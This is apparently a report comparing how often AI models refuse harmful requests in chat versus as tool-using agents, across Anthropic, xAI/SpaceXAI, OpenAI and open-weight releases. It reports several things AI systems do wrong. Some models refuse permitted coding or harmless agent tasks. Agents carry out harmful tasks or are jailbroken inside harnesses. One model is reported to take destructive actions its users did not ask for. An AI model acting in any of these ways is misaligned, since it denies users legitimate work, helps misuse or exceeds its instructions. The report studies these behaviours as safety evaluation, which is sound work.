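The two columns use different requests and grading, and the simulated user is designed to make the conversations difficult. Even so, the drops of 9 to 30 points all exceed the 7-point gap between Opus 5's chat and coding scores. Some of the apparent effect of tools could therefore come from longer interactions. To separate these effects, Anthropic would need to run the same harmful task as a long conversation and as agent work.

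In agent tests, too, results depend on the subject. Anthropic also tested whether agents would run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media, and the fully trained models refused.

The chat results for drugs and disordered eating show that some of these mismatches change from one release to the next, so a change in the difference between chat and agent scores is not a reliable measure of progress. For Anthropic's models, the agents' refusal rates are a better guide.

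### Where progress stalled or reversed

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is the public version and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer and is for approved users. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards, so one set of scores applies to both.

The scores below come from the September card and are not directly comparable with those in the Opus 5 card, because Anthropic had revised its evaluations. For example, Opus 5's refusal rate in Claude Code is 89.00% in the Opus 5 card and 83.6% in the September card.

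| | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless in chat | 97.09% | 96.67% | 96.34% | 94.67% |
| Refused in Claude Code | 90.7% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| Refused in computer use | 85.71% | 84.68% | 93.75% | 85.71% |
| Chat minus coding | 6.4 points | 6.0 points | 12.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Chat minus computer use | 11.4 points | 12.0 points | 2.6 points | 9.0 points |

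Mythos 5.1 refused the same share of computer tasks as Mythos 5 and slightly fewer malicious coding requests. The gap between chat and agent use still narrowed by at least 2 percentage points on both measures, because chat harmlessness fell from 97.09% to 94.67%.

Most of the fall in chat came from requests about illegal drugs, and less of it from disordered eating and targeted violence. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse the request and then give related practical advice. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use.

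The fall in chat scores disappears on claude.ai, where the system prompt corrects most of the replies that caused it. The public versions, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, responded harmlessly to 99.54% and 99.53% of requests there. Using those scores, the gap between chat and computer use is 13.8 points for both models.

Opus 5 still led Mythos 5.1 by 8 points in computer use. It also did better in Anthropic's automated audit, in which AI models probe a new model's behaviour in simulated situations. In the audit for its own card, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. The exception was coding, where Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in September's version of the test.

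The next Opus model did not keep the gain in computer use. Anthropic gives these figures in its summary of the Haiku 5.5 card, which should again stand apart from the earlier tables:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in Claude Code | 88.5% | 81.0% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Refused in computer use | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 82.6% |

Opus 5.5 refused 79.5% of the harmful computer tasks, about 14 points less than Opus 5 in the two earlier cards. The size of the fall is uncertain because the figures come from different documents, but a change in the test is unlikely to explain all of it. Mythos 5.1's score rose from 85.71% in September to 87.5% in October, or two more refusals out of 112. If the October test had been much harder to pass, that score should have fallen too. Opus 5.5 therefore probably did refuse fewer of these tasks than Opus 5, and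 its rate was close to Opus 4.8's 81.70%.

The evidence of a decline in computer use is weaker for Sonnet 5.5. Its score of 79.5% is about 5 points below Sonnet 5's earlier score, a difference that could easily be chance. In coding, Sonnet 5.5's refusal rate was 85.2%, compared with 90.7% for Sonnet 5 in September, and Opus 5.5's was 81.0%, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5. Changes in the test may explain part of these declines, because the same model, Mythos 5.1, scored 1.8 points lower in coding in the second document than in the first. The previous revision of the test lowered Opus 5's score by more than 5 points but slightly raised Mythos 5's, so one model's change can't be used to correct the other models' scores.

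Anthropic's summary gives chat results for particular subjects but no overall chat score to compare with these agent figures. If Opus 5.5's chat harmlessness is between Mythos 5.1's 94.67% and Opus 4.8's 97.46%, its gap between chat and computer use would be roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with 15.76 for Opus 4.8. On that assumption, the computer-use gap had returned to about its May level.

Anthropic compares the two Opus models on only one chat score, which fell slightly. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.89% of requests about disordered eating, and Opus 5.5 to 95.64%.

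### The price of more refusals

An agent could refuse every malicious request by refusing all work that resembles hacking, but it would then be useless to people who test systems to protect them. The permitted requests in the coding test show how much useful work a model refuses.

In the Opus 5 card, Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate for malicious coding requests and by far the lowest success rate on permitted ones:

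| | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |

With 610 runs in each set, these percentages mean that Sonnet 5 refused about 21 more malicious requests than Opus 5 and failed to complete about 50 more permitted ones. That is a poor trade-off unless the malicious requests would have done much more harm than the permitted ones would have done good.

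Sonnet 5 was also the most cautious of these models in chat. It refused 0.59% of acceptable requests on the API and 1.54% on claude.ai, compared with 0.09% and 0.47% for Opus 5. It didn't complete 8% of permitted coding requests, a much higher rate that a developer would have missed by looking only at over-refusal in chat.

The tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and completing permitted ones looks better in the September card, where Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 succeeded on 96.9% of permitted requests and Opus 5 on 99.7%. Combined with the refusal rates in that card, these figures mean that Sonnet 5 refused about 43 more malicious requests than Opus 5 and left about 17 more permitted ones undone. In both cards, more refusals of malicious requests came with fewer completed permitted ones, but the loss was smaller than the gain in the September card and larger in the other.

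Mythos Preview seems to show a similar tradeoff. In the transcription of its card in *Claude Code*, it refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 but completed fewer permitted requests. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic did not give all three models the same reminders during the test.

But models that refuse more malicious requests don't always complete so many fewer permitted ones. In the Opus 5 card, Mythos 5's refusal rate for malicious requests was only about 2 points lower than Sonnet 5's, and it completed nearly all the permitted ones. In the September card, the two models refused malicious requests equally often, and Mythos 5 again completed more of the permitted ones. Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious requests than Haiku 4.5 and completed more permitted ones, so it must have become better at telling the two apart, not simply more cautious.

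A good system prompt can also make chat safer while adding few unnecessary refusals. Fable 5.1's harmlessness was almost 5 points higher on claude.ai than on the API, and it refused 0.34% of acceptable requests on claude.ai and none on the API.

The computer-use test contains 112 harmful tasks and no permitted ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was much more capable at ordinary computer work than Opus 4.8, so it was not simply refusing all computer use. But it may have become too cautious about legitimate tasks that resemble the harmful ones, such as researching a named person for a journalist. If so, some of Opus 5.5's lower refusal rate could be a correction. Anthropic could check by giving Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 a matching set of permitted computer tasks, as it already does for coding.

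## What do OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta report about their agents?

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published results from the same agent test for five releases. Grok went along with 14% of the harmful tasks in August 2025 and 30% in April 2026, while it refused nearly every harmful request in chat. OpenAI reports near-perfect refusal of malware requests for three successive coding models, which leaves almost no room to measure progress. Neither company's figures show that the gap has narrowed.

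These figures cover the Grok models and OpenAI's Codex coding models, but not Google's Gemini agents, Meta's Muse agents or OpenAI's other agents, such as Operator, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra.

### How xAI tests chat and agents

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a chat test with thousands of requests that show clear criminal intent, translated into six languages. Another model judges whether Grok refused. xAI tests agent use with AgentHarm, the 2024 benchmark of openly malicious tasks with simulated tools.

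The chat test and AgentHarm cover different harms. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) lists the crimes in the chat test, including child sexual exploitation, terrorism, hacking, weapons, illegal drugs and attacks on infrastructure. The list does not include copyright, disinformation, harassment or hate, which are four of AgentHarm's eleven categories. Grok may carry out some tasks in these four categories because xAI never trained it to refuse them, and it might help with the same requests in chat too.

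That could account for a lot of the measured gap. The four categories make up 36% of AgentHarm, and no Grok release complied with that large a share of the tasks. The size of this effect is unknown because xAI doesn't publish results by category. xAI could measure it by giving Grok the AgentHarm tasks as chat requests.

xAI is also unclear about what its AgentHarm figure counts. It calls the figure an "answer rate" in the 2025 cards and a "violation rate" in 2026. In some cards it describes AgentHarm as a measure of how often a model completes harmful tasks, and in others as a measure of refusals. If the figure counts completed tasks, a more capable agent would score worse even if it refused just as often.

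xAI publishes chat results with jailbreaks, and Grok still refused almost every request in those tests. For agents, it publishes AgentHarm results only without jailbreaks. The 2024 jailbreak results showed that an agent's good score on plain requests reveals little about how it responds to a user who tries to jailbreak it.

### Five releases on AgentHarm

The table combines results from those two cards and those from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The last column is the AgentHarm rate minus the chat rate, a rough estimate of the chat-to-agent gap.

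| | Went along with in chat | Went along with on AgentHarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 0% | 17% | 17 points |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning (September 2025) | 0% | 8% | 8 points |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning (November 2025) | 7% | 14% | 7 points |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 5% | 4% | −1 point |
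| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

The 2025 results show no clear trend. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning complied with harmful tasks less often than Grok 4, by 6 percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance. If xAI used AgentHarm's 66 underlying public tasks, the margin of error could be as large as 11 percentage points either way.

Reasoning had no consistent effect either. It slightly lowered Grok 4 Fast's AgentHarm rate, but Grok 4.1 complied with more harmful requests when it reasoned first, both in chat and on AgentHarm.

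Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 with reasoning both went along with 14% of the agent tasks. The measured gap between chat and agent use fell from 14 points to 7 only because the chat results changed, so it is no evidence that the agent became safer. Chat behaviour may not have changed either. xAI says it had mistakenly used only the English requests in earlier tests, while the Grok 4.1 results cover all six languages, and it warns that the new chat results are not directly comparable with the old ones.

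The result for Grok 4.20 is harder to dismiss as chance. Its AgentHarm rate was 16 points higher than that of Grok 4.1 with reasoning, which exceeds even the cautious margin of error of about 14 points, calculated as if the test had only 66 tasks. In chat, Grok 4.20 refused nearly all harmful requests in the multilingual test. The 30-point difference between its chat and agent results is the largest for any Grok release in the table.

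Grok 4.20's AgentHarm rate is also about twice the 2024 rates of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though well below GPT-4o's. These comparisons are approximate because xAI may have used a different system prompt or scoring method.

A change in the system prompt could also explain some of the increase between Grok releases. xAI included its safety policy in the system prompt when it tested the first three models in the table. It reports that Grok was less willing to do AgentHarm tasks with the policy, but does not give the rate without it. It tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt from its products, and does not describe the prompt for Grok 4.20's AgentHarm test. In 2024, adding a safety instruction changed GPT-4o's refusal rate by about twice the difference between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

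xAI doesn't discuss the increase. It writes that Grok 4.20 "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, the same words it used for Grok 4.1, and it doesn't print the earlier rates next to the new one. A reader would have to open the older cards to see that the rate had doubled.

Grok 4.20 can also run in a multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together. xAI reports chat refusals for this more autonomous mode but no AgentHarm result.

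### Chat and agent misuse in the same audit

The Grok 4.20 card also contains a better comparison between releases. xAI ran an automated audit on three models, using a tool based on Anthropic's Petri 2.0. The tool turns handwritten outlines into detailed scenarios that pressure a model to behave badly. xAI reports how often each model cooperated with misuse.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
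| Cooperated in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperated as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Cooperated as an agent whose system prompt encouraged misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Chat-to-agent gap, without such a prompt | −3 points | −9 points | 4 points |

Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse more often in chat than as agents, so their gaps are negative. Grok 4.20 has a small positive gap. From Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20, the gap changed as follows:

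Narrowing = 6 points more agentic harmlessness − 19 points more chat harmlessness = −13 points

The agent became safer, but chat improved about three times as much, so the gap widened by 13 points. Agent users would still be better off with Grok 4.20 in these scenarios. Compared with Grok 4, Grok 4.20 was slightly safer in chat and about equally safe in agent use.

Grok appears to have become a safer agent between 4.1 and 4.20 according to the audit, but a less safe one according to AgentHarm. The audit has the advantage of testing all three models with the same tool. However, xAI doesn't say how many scenarios there were or whether the chat and agent scenarios contain matching requests, so small differences between the rates may mean nothing.

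System prompts may explain why the two results seem to conflict. When the prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of agent scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes this increase to the newer model following system prompts better. AgentHarm's default prompt pushes the model to use its tools, though it doesn't encourage misuse. If xAI used that prompt, Grok 4.20 may have followed it more closely than earlier models and carried out more of the harmful tasks. xAI could test this by running all its models on AgentHarm with the same few system prompts.

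The change was not limited to users' harmful requests, since Grok 4.20 also did worse than Grok 4.1 in xAI's prompt injection test.

### HackerBench

xAI now does business as SpaceXAI. In its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the company no longer reports AgentHarm, so it is unclear whether the 30% rate has come down. Its main published test of harmful technical tasks is now HackerBench, an internal set of cybersecurity exercises.

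SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes HackerBench as a set of exercises modeled on capture-the-flag contests, in which participants break into systems built for practice. A model has to combine several skills, such as gathering information about a system and exploiting its weaknesses. Some requests are harmful or dual-use (able to help either an attacker or a defender), and SpaceXAI thinks the model should refuse them. Others are benign and test whether the model refuses requests it should accept.

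Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful and dual-use requests in HackerBench, compared with 7.8% for Grok 4.5, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) as revised on 17 August. A figure of 16.7% for Grok 4.6 has also circulated. It may come from the first version of the card, published on 12 August, because SpaceXAI corrected the HackerBench results, among others, in the revision.

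The results don't show that the newer model did better either. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of requests, but even with 1,000 of them, the 0.9-point difference would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

It is also unclear whether HackerBench measures agent use. Its exercises require a model to gather information and break into a system, which would normally involve tools, and SpaceXAI mentions a "constrained environment". But SpaceXAI lists no tools and names no harness for HackerBench, although it names one for the other three cybersecurity tests in the Grok 4.6 card. The model may have tools for the exercises but receive the harmful requests as prompts that it can refuse or answer in text.

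SpaceXAI also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| | Harmful or dual-use requests complied with | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

This table, from OpenAI's competitor SpaceXAI, includes two OpenAI releases. GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance rate on harmful and dual-use requests was nearly 11 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's. The newer model may be less safe, or OpenAI may have decided to allow more security work. SpaceXAI doesn't report harmful and dual-use requests separately, so its figures can't distinguish the two explanations. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.5.

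The same problem affects the ranking of developers. SpaceXAI decided which dual-use requests a model should refuse, and it had presumably trained Grok to follow the same policy. Opus 4.8 complied about twice as often in HackerBench with its standard safeguards on as it did in Anthropic's own coding test without them. HackerBench probably includes some requests that Anthropic permits.

Because SpaceXAI left each product's standard safeguards on during the test, a change between releases could also come from better filters alone.

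In chat, Grok 4.5 complied with 1.10% of harmful requests and Grok 4.6 with 0.93%. The harmful intent in these requests ranged from obvious to well hidden. Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks but worse on StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, where compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

Grok 4.5's HackerBench rate is 6.7 points higher than its chat rate, and Grok 4.6's is 6.0 points higher. This change is too small to be evidence of a narrowing gap, even if HackerBench does measure agents.

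SpaceXAI says its general refusal results also apply to Grok Build, its coding agent. But the requests in that test resemble ordinary chat traffic, and the company does not explain how it checked that Grok Build refuses them just as often when it has tools, which a paired test would need to show.

### Biology tasks in several harnesses

SpaceXAI reports one result that clearly comes from agents. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested Grok 4.6 in several harnesses on dangerous "red-team" tasks and on routine biology work. According to SpaceXAI, the model refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model in the test to score above 50% on both measures.

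SpaceXAI's own tests with dangerous biology and chemistry questions look far more reassuring. Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the questions in both subjects, up from 97.9% in biology and 96.7% in chemistry for Grok 4.5. Refusals also rose from 83.3% to 90.7% on a separate set of severe dual-use biology requests, which are not malicious but could contribute to dangerous work.

Much of the gap of about 41 points between 100% and 59.2% may have nothing to do with tools. LatchBio's tasks may be more ambiguous than SpaceXAI's questions. The safeguards may also differ. SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5 on dangerous questions with all its safeguards on, while LatchBio attributes Grok 4.6's refusals mainly to the model rather than to filters. Still, the result shows that near-perfect refusal of dangerous questions can coexist with much less reliable refusal in a harness.

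LatchBio also calls the result a significant improvement over earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested. This suggests SpaceXAI made the agent safer during development, but it does not show how the released model compares with Grok 4.5.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) compares three models made for Codex, the company's coding agent, on malware requests that OpenAI's policy experts chose. The first Codex model, codex-1, refused 98% of the requests. Its successors, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both refused 100%.

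This comparison across releases on the same test suggests safer behaviour, but the improvement is only 2 points. Scores are now perfect, so the test could detect a decline in a later model's safety but not a further improvement. The perfect scores also don't mean that the models would refuse all malware requests, because OpenAI used these cases to check whether its malware training had worked.

OpenAI does not state whether the models had tools in this test. The training examples included code and descriptions of computer environments, so the test cases may resemble agent work. But if the models only had to refuse in text, the test could have missed harmful tool calls.

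The malware test also covers just one kind of harm. For other kinds, OpenAI relies partly on ChatGPT's safety training, which it intends to carry over to related coding tasks. Its example is a request to build a website for selling illegal drugs. The malware score doesn't measure whether the training carries over in such cases. This needs testing because GPT-4o did poorly on AgentHarm, a benchmark that contains a very similar task.

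For chat, OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations based on cases that its existing models had handled badly. A reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max generally did as well as or better than GPT-5.1-thinking, a general-purpose model. OpenAI introduced these conversations because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on the older chat tests, but it had not yet made the malware test harder in the same way.

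Subtracting the malware score from the chat score would be meaningless because the chat test consists of hard cases on many subjects, while the models refuse every request in the malware test. The gap could be negative, which would make the models look safer as agents only because the agent test was easier.

OpenAI cautions that the chat results do not reflect the real risks of a coding model, which it does not intend for general conversation. The card also covers prompt injection and accidentally destroying users' work, but neither has a counterpart in chat.

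### Which documents allow a comparison

The trade news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes specific cases of the model overstepping its instructions, such as taking destructive actions the user had not asked for. These cases are useful warnings, but they can't show a trend without a rate for an earlier model on the same tasks.

Forkast criticised SpaceXAI for releasing Grok 4.5 without a model card or any safety results. SpaceXAI has since published a card, dated 14 July 2026, that compares Grok 4.5 with OpenAI and Anthropic models but gives no safety scores for an earlier Grok. Readers could not compare Grok 4.5 with a later Grok until the Grok 4.6 card appeared in August.

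Anthropic's figures, from the previous section, are included in the table for comparison.

| Test | Earlier models on the same test? | Change in agents | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding and computer use | Yes, though it revised some tests between cards | Small models safer, larger models mixed | Almost certainly narrower for small models, no steady trend for larger ones |
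| xAI, AgentHarm | Yes, in separate cards and possibly with different prompts | Worse in Grok 4.20 | Apparently wider, but from unmatched requests |
| xAI, misuse audit | Yes, three models in one card | Grok 4.20 safer than Grok 4.1, about the same as Grok 4 | Wider, mainly because chat improved |
| SpaceXAI, HackerBench | Yes, two models | No clear change, and use of tools unconfirmed | Cannot tell |
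| OpenAI, malware refusals | Yes, three models | Slightly safer, then at the ceiling, with use of tools unconfirmed | Cannot tell |

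## Do independent tests find the same narrowing?

Independent tests only partly confirm the narrowing. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's newer agents complete far fewer harmful tasks than GPT-4o did, so the gap has probably narrowed for those models on requests without a jailbreak. A jailbreak that defeated most Claude and Gemini agents in 2024 works much less often on their successors. Without a jailbreak, the changes in Claude and Gemini agents are too small to show a trend. In one study, researchers jailbroke two OpenAI releases, both alone and as agents, and found a much wider gap in the newer release.

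Most of these tests measure safety in either chat or agent use, but not both. The later runs of AgentHarm have no matching chat test, and the studies that tracked chat safety across releases tested the models without tools.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in one study

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on AgentHarm, the 2024 benchmark of openly malicious tasks. GPT-4o had a harm score of 31%, and GPT-5 scored 11%. One team tested both models in the same way, so these results are more reliable than comparing a new result with one from 2024. The team works at Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, so the test is not fully independent.

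The study reports that neither model refused any harmful task, but that count must be incomplete. GPT-4o scored 80% on the harmless versions of the tasks, so its harm score should have been close to 80% if it had really tried to complete every harmful one. In this part of the study, the models had no refusal tool, which an agent can call to stop work and explain why. The researchers probably counted only calls to that tool and missed refusals in ordinary text.

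GPT-5 also scored lower on the harmless tasks (68%), so part of its lower harm score could reflect weaker performance in this harness. Dividing each model's harm score by its score on harmless tasks roughly corrects for this. The resulting ratio is about 39% for GPT-4o and about 16% for GPT-5, so most of the improvement remains.

GPT-5's harm score also limits its gap on this test to at most about 11 points, however safe it is in chat. In the small chat comparison from 2024, GPT-4o had a gap of about 23 points. The gap has probably shrunk, but part of the difference could come from the harness, because GPT-4o scored lower here than it did in 2024.

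Agarwal and colleagues then changed the harness by giving both models the refusal tool and having them check whether an action was safe before taking it. The harm scores fell to 7% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-5, and the models refused 92% and 91% of the harmful tasks, respectively. With these additions, the older model was almost as safe as the newer one. The new harness lowered GPT-4o's harm score by 24 points, more than the 20-point difference between the two models in the plain harness. But the models now also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks.

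### AgentHarm on the models of late 2025

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight newer models on AgentHarm. The study mainly examines whether agents behave differently when they know something about the user, but it first ran the benchmark in its standard form. The table compares five of those standard results with the 2024 results for earlier models from the same developers.

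| 2024 model | Harm score | Later model | Harm score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | GPT-5.2 | 10.1% | −38.3 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | −46.5 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | −8.9 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | +0.2 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3% | +7.6 points |

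These comparisons use scores from two studies, and scores can vary widely between studies. GPT-4o's harm score was 48.4% in the 2024 paper and 31% in the test by Agarwal and colleagues, a difference of 17 points for a model with the same name. The task sets also differ. Yildirim used 176 public tasks. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), another study based on AgentHarm, describes these as versions of 44 underlying tasks in eight categories. The 2024 scores come from 66 underlying tasks, and the full benchmark has eleven categories.

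Only the OpenAI changes are clearly larger than 17 points. The Claude and Gemini changes could come entirely from differences between the studies, or from chance. The margin of error on the change between the two Opus models could be as large as 11 points because there are so few underlying tasks.

OpenAI's newer model improved by completing less of the harmful work it accepted, without refusing more often. GPT-5.2 refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks, the same share as GPT-4o in 2024, but its harm score was about a fifth of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 90.1% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse. GPT-5.2 can have scored at most about 20% on the tasks it didn't refuse, even if its whole harm score came from them.

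GPT-5.2 scored 62.3% on the harmless tasks, so lack of skill doesn't explain its low harm score. It may have left out the harmful steps, or refused in words that the refusal judge didn't recognise. Under a jailbreak, its refusal rate rose to 56.8% but its harm score more than doubled to 23.7%, so it could evidently do more of the harmful tasks than it did without the jailbreak.

Refusal rates were usually a better measure of safety than harm scores for the 2024 models, but the reverse is true for GPT-5.2. Refusal rates alone would show no progress in OpenAI's agents since GPT-4o.

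Anthropic's newer models show the reverse problem, refusing many harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 94.3% of the harmful tasks, compared with 85.2% for Claude 3 Opus, but it also refused 27.8% of the harmless ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.3%. In 2024, the models tested almost never refused harmless tasks. Refusals therefore rose far more on harmless tasks than on harmful ones between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.5, although the two studies may have judged refusals slightly differently. Part of Opus 4.5's low harm score may come from general caution about the subjects in this benchmark.

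Yildirim also shows that these rates depend on what the user says about themselves. Adding a few lines in which the user describes an ordinary job and hobbies raised GPT-5.2's refusals of harmful tasks from 48.9% to 52.8%. Adding one more sentence, in which the user mentions a mental health condition, raised them to 59.1%. The task, tools and grading stayed the same. A 10-point difference between two releases could therefore come from small differences in the prompt.

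### A jailbreak from 2024, two years on

Claude and Gemini agents have improved most clearly at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training. Yildirim used a jailbreak similar to the one that defeated most of the strongest agents of 2024 in the original AgentHarm study.

| Model | Refused under the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024 study) | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8% |
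| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024 study) | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.9% |

These changes of 69 and 41 points are far too large for the choice of tasks to explain. In 2024, the jailbreak produced a 43-point gap between chat and agent use in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet 4.5 refused 85.8% of the jailbroken tasks as an agent, so even if it refused all of them in chat, its gap in refusals under this jailbreak would be about 14 points.

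But this jailbreak is public and developers have had plenty of time to train against it, so resisting it doesn't show that the agents would resist a new one. Not every developer's models resist even this one. DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, refused 47.7% of the harmful tasks without the jailbreak and none with it, and its harm score rose from 38.9% to 85.3%.

### Open-weight models

The study by Agarwal and colleagues includes two generations of Qwen, the open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

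| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 18% | 9% |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% | 86% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% | 13% |
| Score on harmless tasks not refused | 51% | 66% |

The newer model refused more harmful tasks without refusing more harmless ones, and it did better work on the harmless tasks it accepted. Its harm score fell by 9 points, but that drop is within the margin of error if the study used the same 44 underlying tasks. The newer model is also smaller and reasons before it answers, so age is not the only difference between the two models.

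The Qwen models' harness apparently included a way to refuse from the start, so it would be unfair to compare their refusal rates with the much lower rates of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the plain harness. In the safer harness, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused more harmful tasks than either Qwen model and had lower harm scores.

Nawal and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of agent, with one tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page. The seven open-weight models include an earlier and a later model from each of two developers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 42.2% of the requests, and the later, smaller Llama-3.2-3B to 32.8%. For Mistral AI's models, the rate rose from 67.2% for Mistral-7B to 78.7% for the later, larger Mistral-Nemo-12B.

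Counting only tool calls would greatly exaggerate that decline. Mistral-7B called the tool on 7.8% of harmful requests and Mistral-Nemo on 89.9%, but the share of harmful answers was only about 12 percentage points higher for Mistral-Nemo.

Neither pair provides much evidence about recent training, because all four models date from 2024 or earlier and the models within each pair differ in size. The study also reports no chat-only refusal rates for these models, so it can't show whether the gap between chat and agent use changed for either developer.

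### Two OpenAI releases, alone and as science agents

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* comes closest to measuring a change in the gap. It compares OpenAI models alone with the same models inside harnesses built for scientific work. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which an automated jailbreak succeeded, for each model alone and in CACTUS, a harness for chemistry.

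| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56% | 2% |
| Same model in CACTUS | 36% | 60% |
| Chat-to-agent gap | −20 points | 58 points |

GPT-5.2 was safer in the harness than alone. For GPT-5.5 the order reversed. On its own, the newer model resisted nearly every attack, but in CACTUS the attack succeeded more often than it had against GPT-5.2. The change splits as follows:

Widening = 54 points more chat harmlessness + 24 points less agentic harmlessness = 78 points

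More than two thirds of the widening comes from a safety improvement in chat that did not carry over to the agent, and the remaining 24 points come from a decline in the agent's safety. A second chemistry harness, ChemToolAgent, produced the same 60% success rate for GPT-5.5, so the result isn't specific to CACTUS.

Each figure comes from one evaluation of 50 requests. If the results are treated as independent samples, the margin of error is about 19 points for the 24-point decline and about 24 points for the 78-point widening. Automated jailbreaks also depend partly on luck in finding a prompt that works, and the study did not repeat the search to measure how much this affects the results. The widening is almost certainly real in this test, but the decline in the agent is less certain.

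The result also applies only to users who attack the model. When given direct requests instead, GPT-6-Luna, a later OpenAI model in the study, gave harmful answers to 2.7% of them alone and 1.3% in DrugAgent, a harness for drug research. Both rates are so low that the gap is negligible.

In that same comparison, GPT-6-Luna's explicit refusals fell from 46.0% when the model ran alone to 8.7% in the harness, but harmful answers did not increase. The study detected refusals by keyword, so it would not have counted an answer that avoided the harmful part without saying no. In CACTUS, GPT-5.5's refusals under attack fell from 80% to 8% and harm rose, so a drop in refusals alone does not show whether harm increased.

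AgentHarm and the science tests therefore don't contradict each other. OpenAI's agents became much less likely to carry out plain harmful tasks, but a determined attacker could still get past GPT-5.5's safeguards by using a harness.

### What the paired tests measure

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models that were current in February 2026, in 17,420 usable runs over two days. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. Each played an assistant in a regulated field such as finance, law or drug trials, with tools that gave access to invented private records. A run counted as unsafe if the model tried to make a forbidden tool call, even if something blocked it.

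Results varied widely by field. With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 98% of human resources runs but only 49% of computer infrastructure runs, where the six models averaged 21%. Across all fields, adding a safety instruction to the system prompt raised Claude's share of runs with no forbidden call from 80% to 95%.

The models also differed in how often their written refusals came with a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, this happened in 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals and 7.2% of Claude's. The other four models were between 34% and 53%. With the safety instruction, the rates fell to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek.

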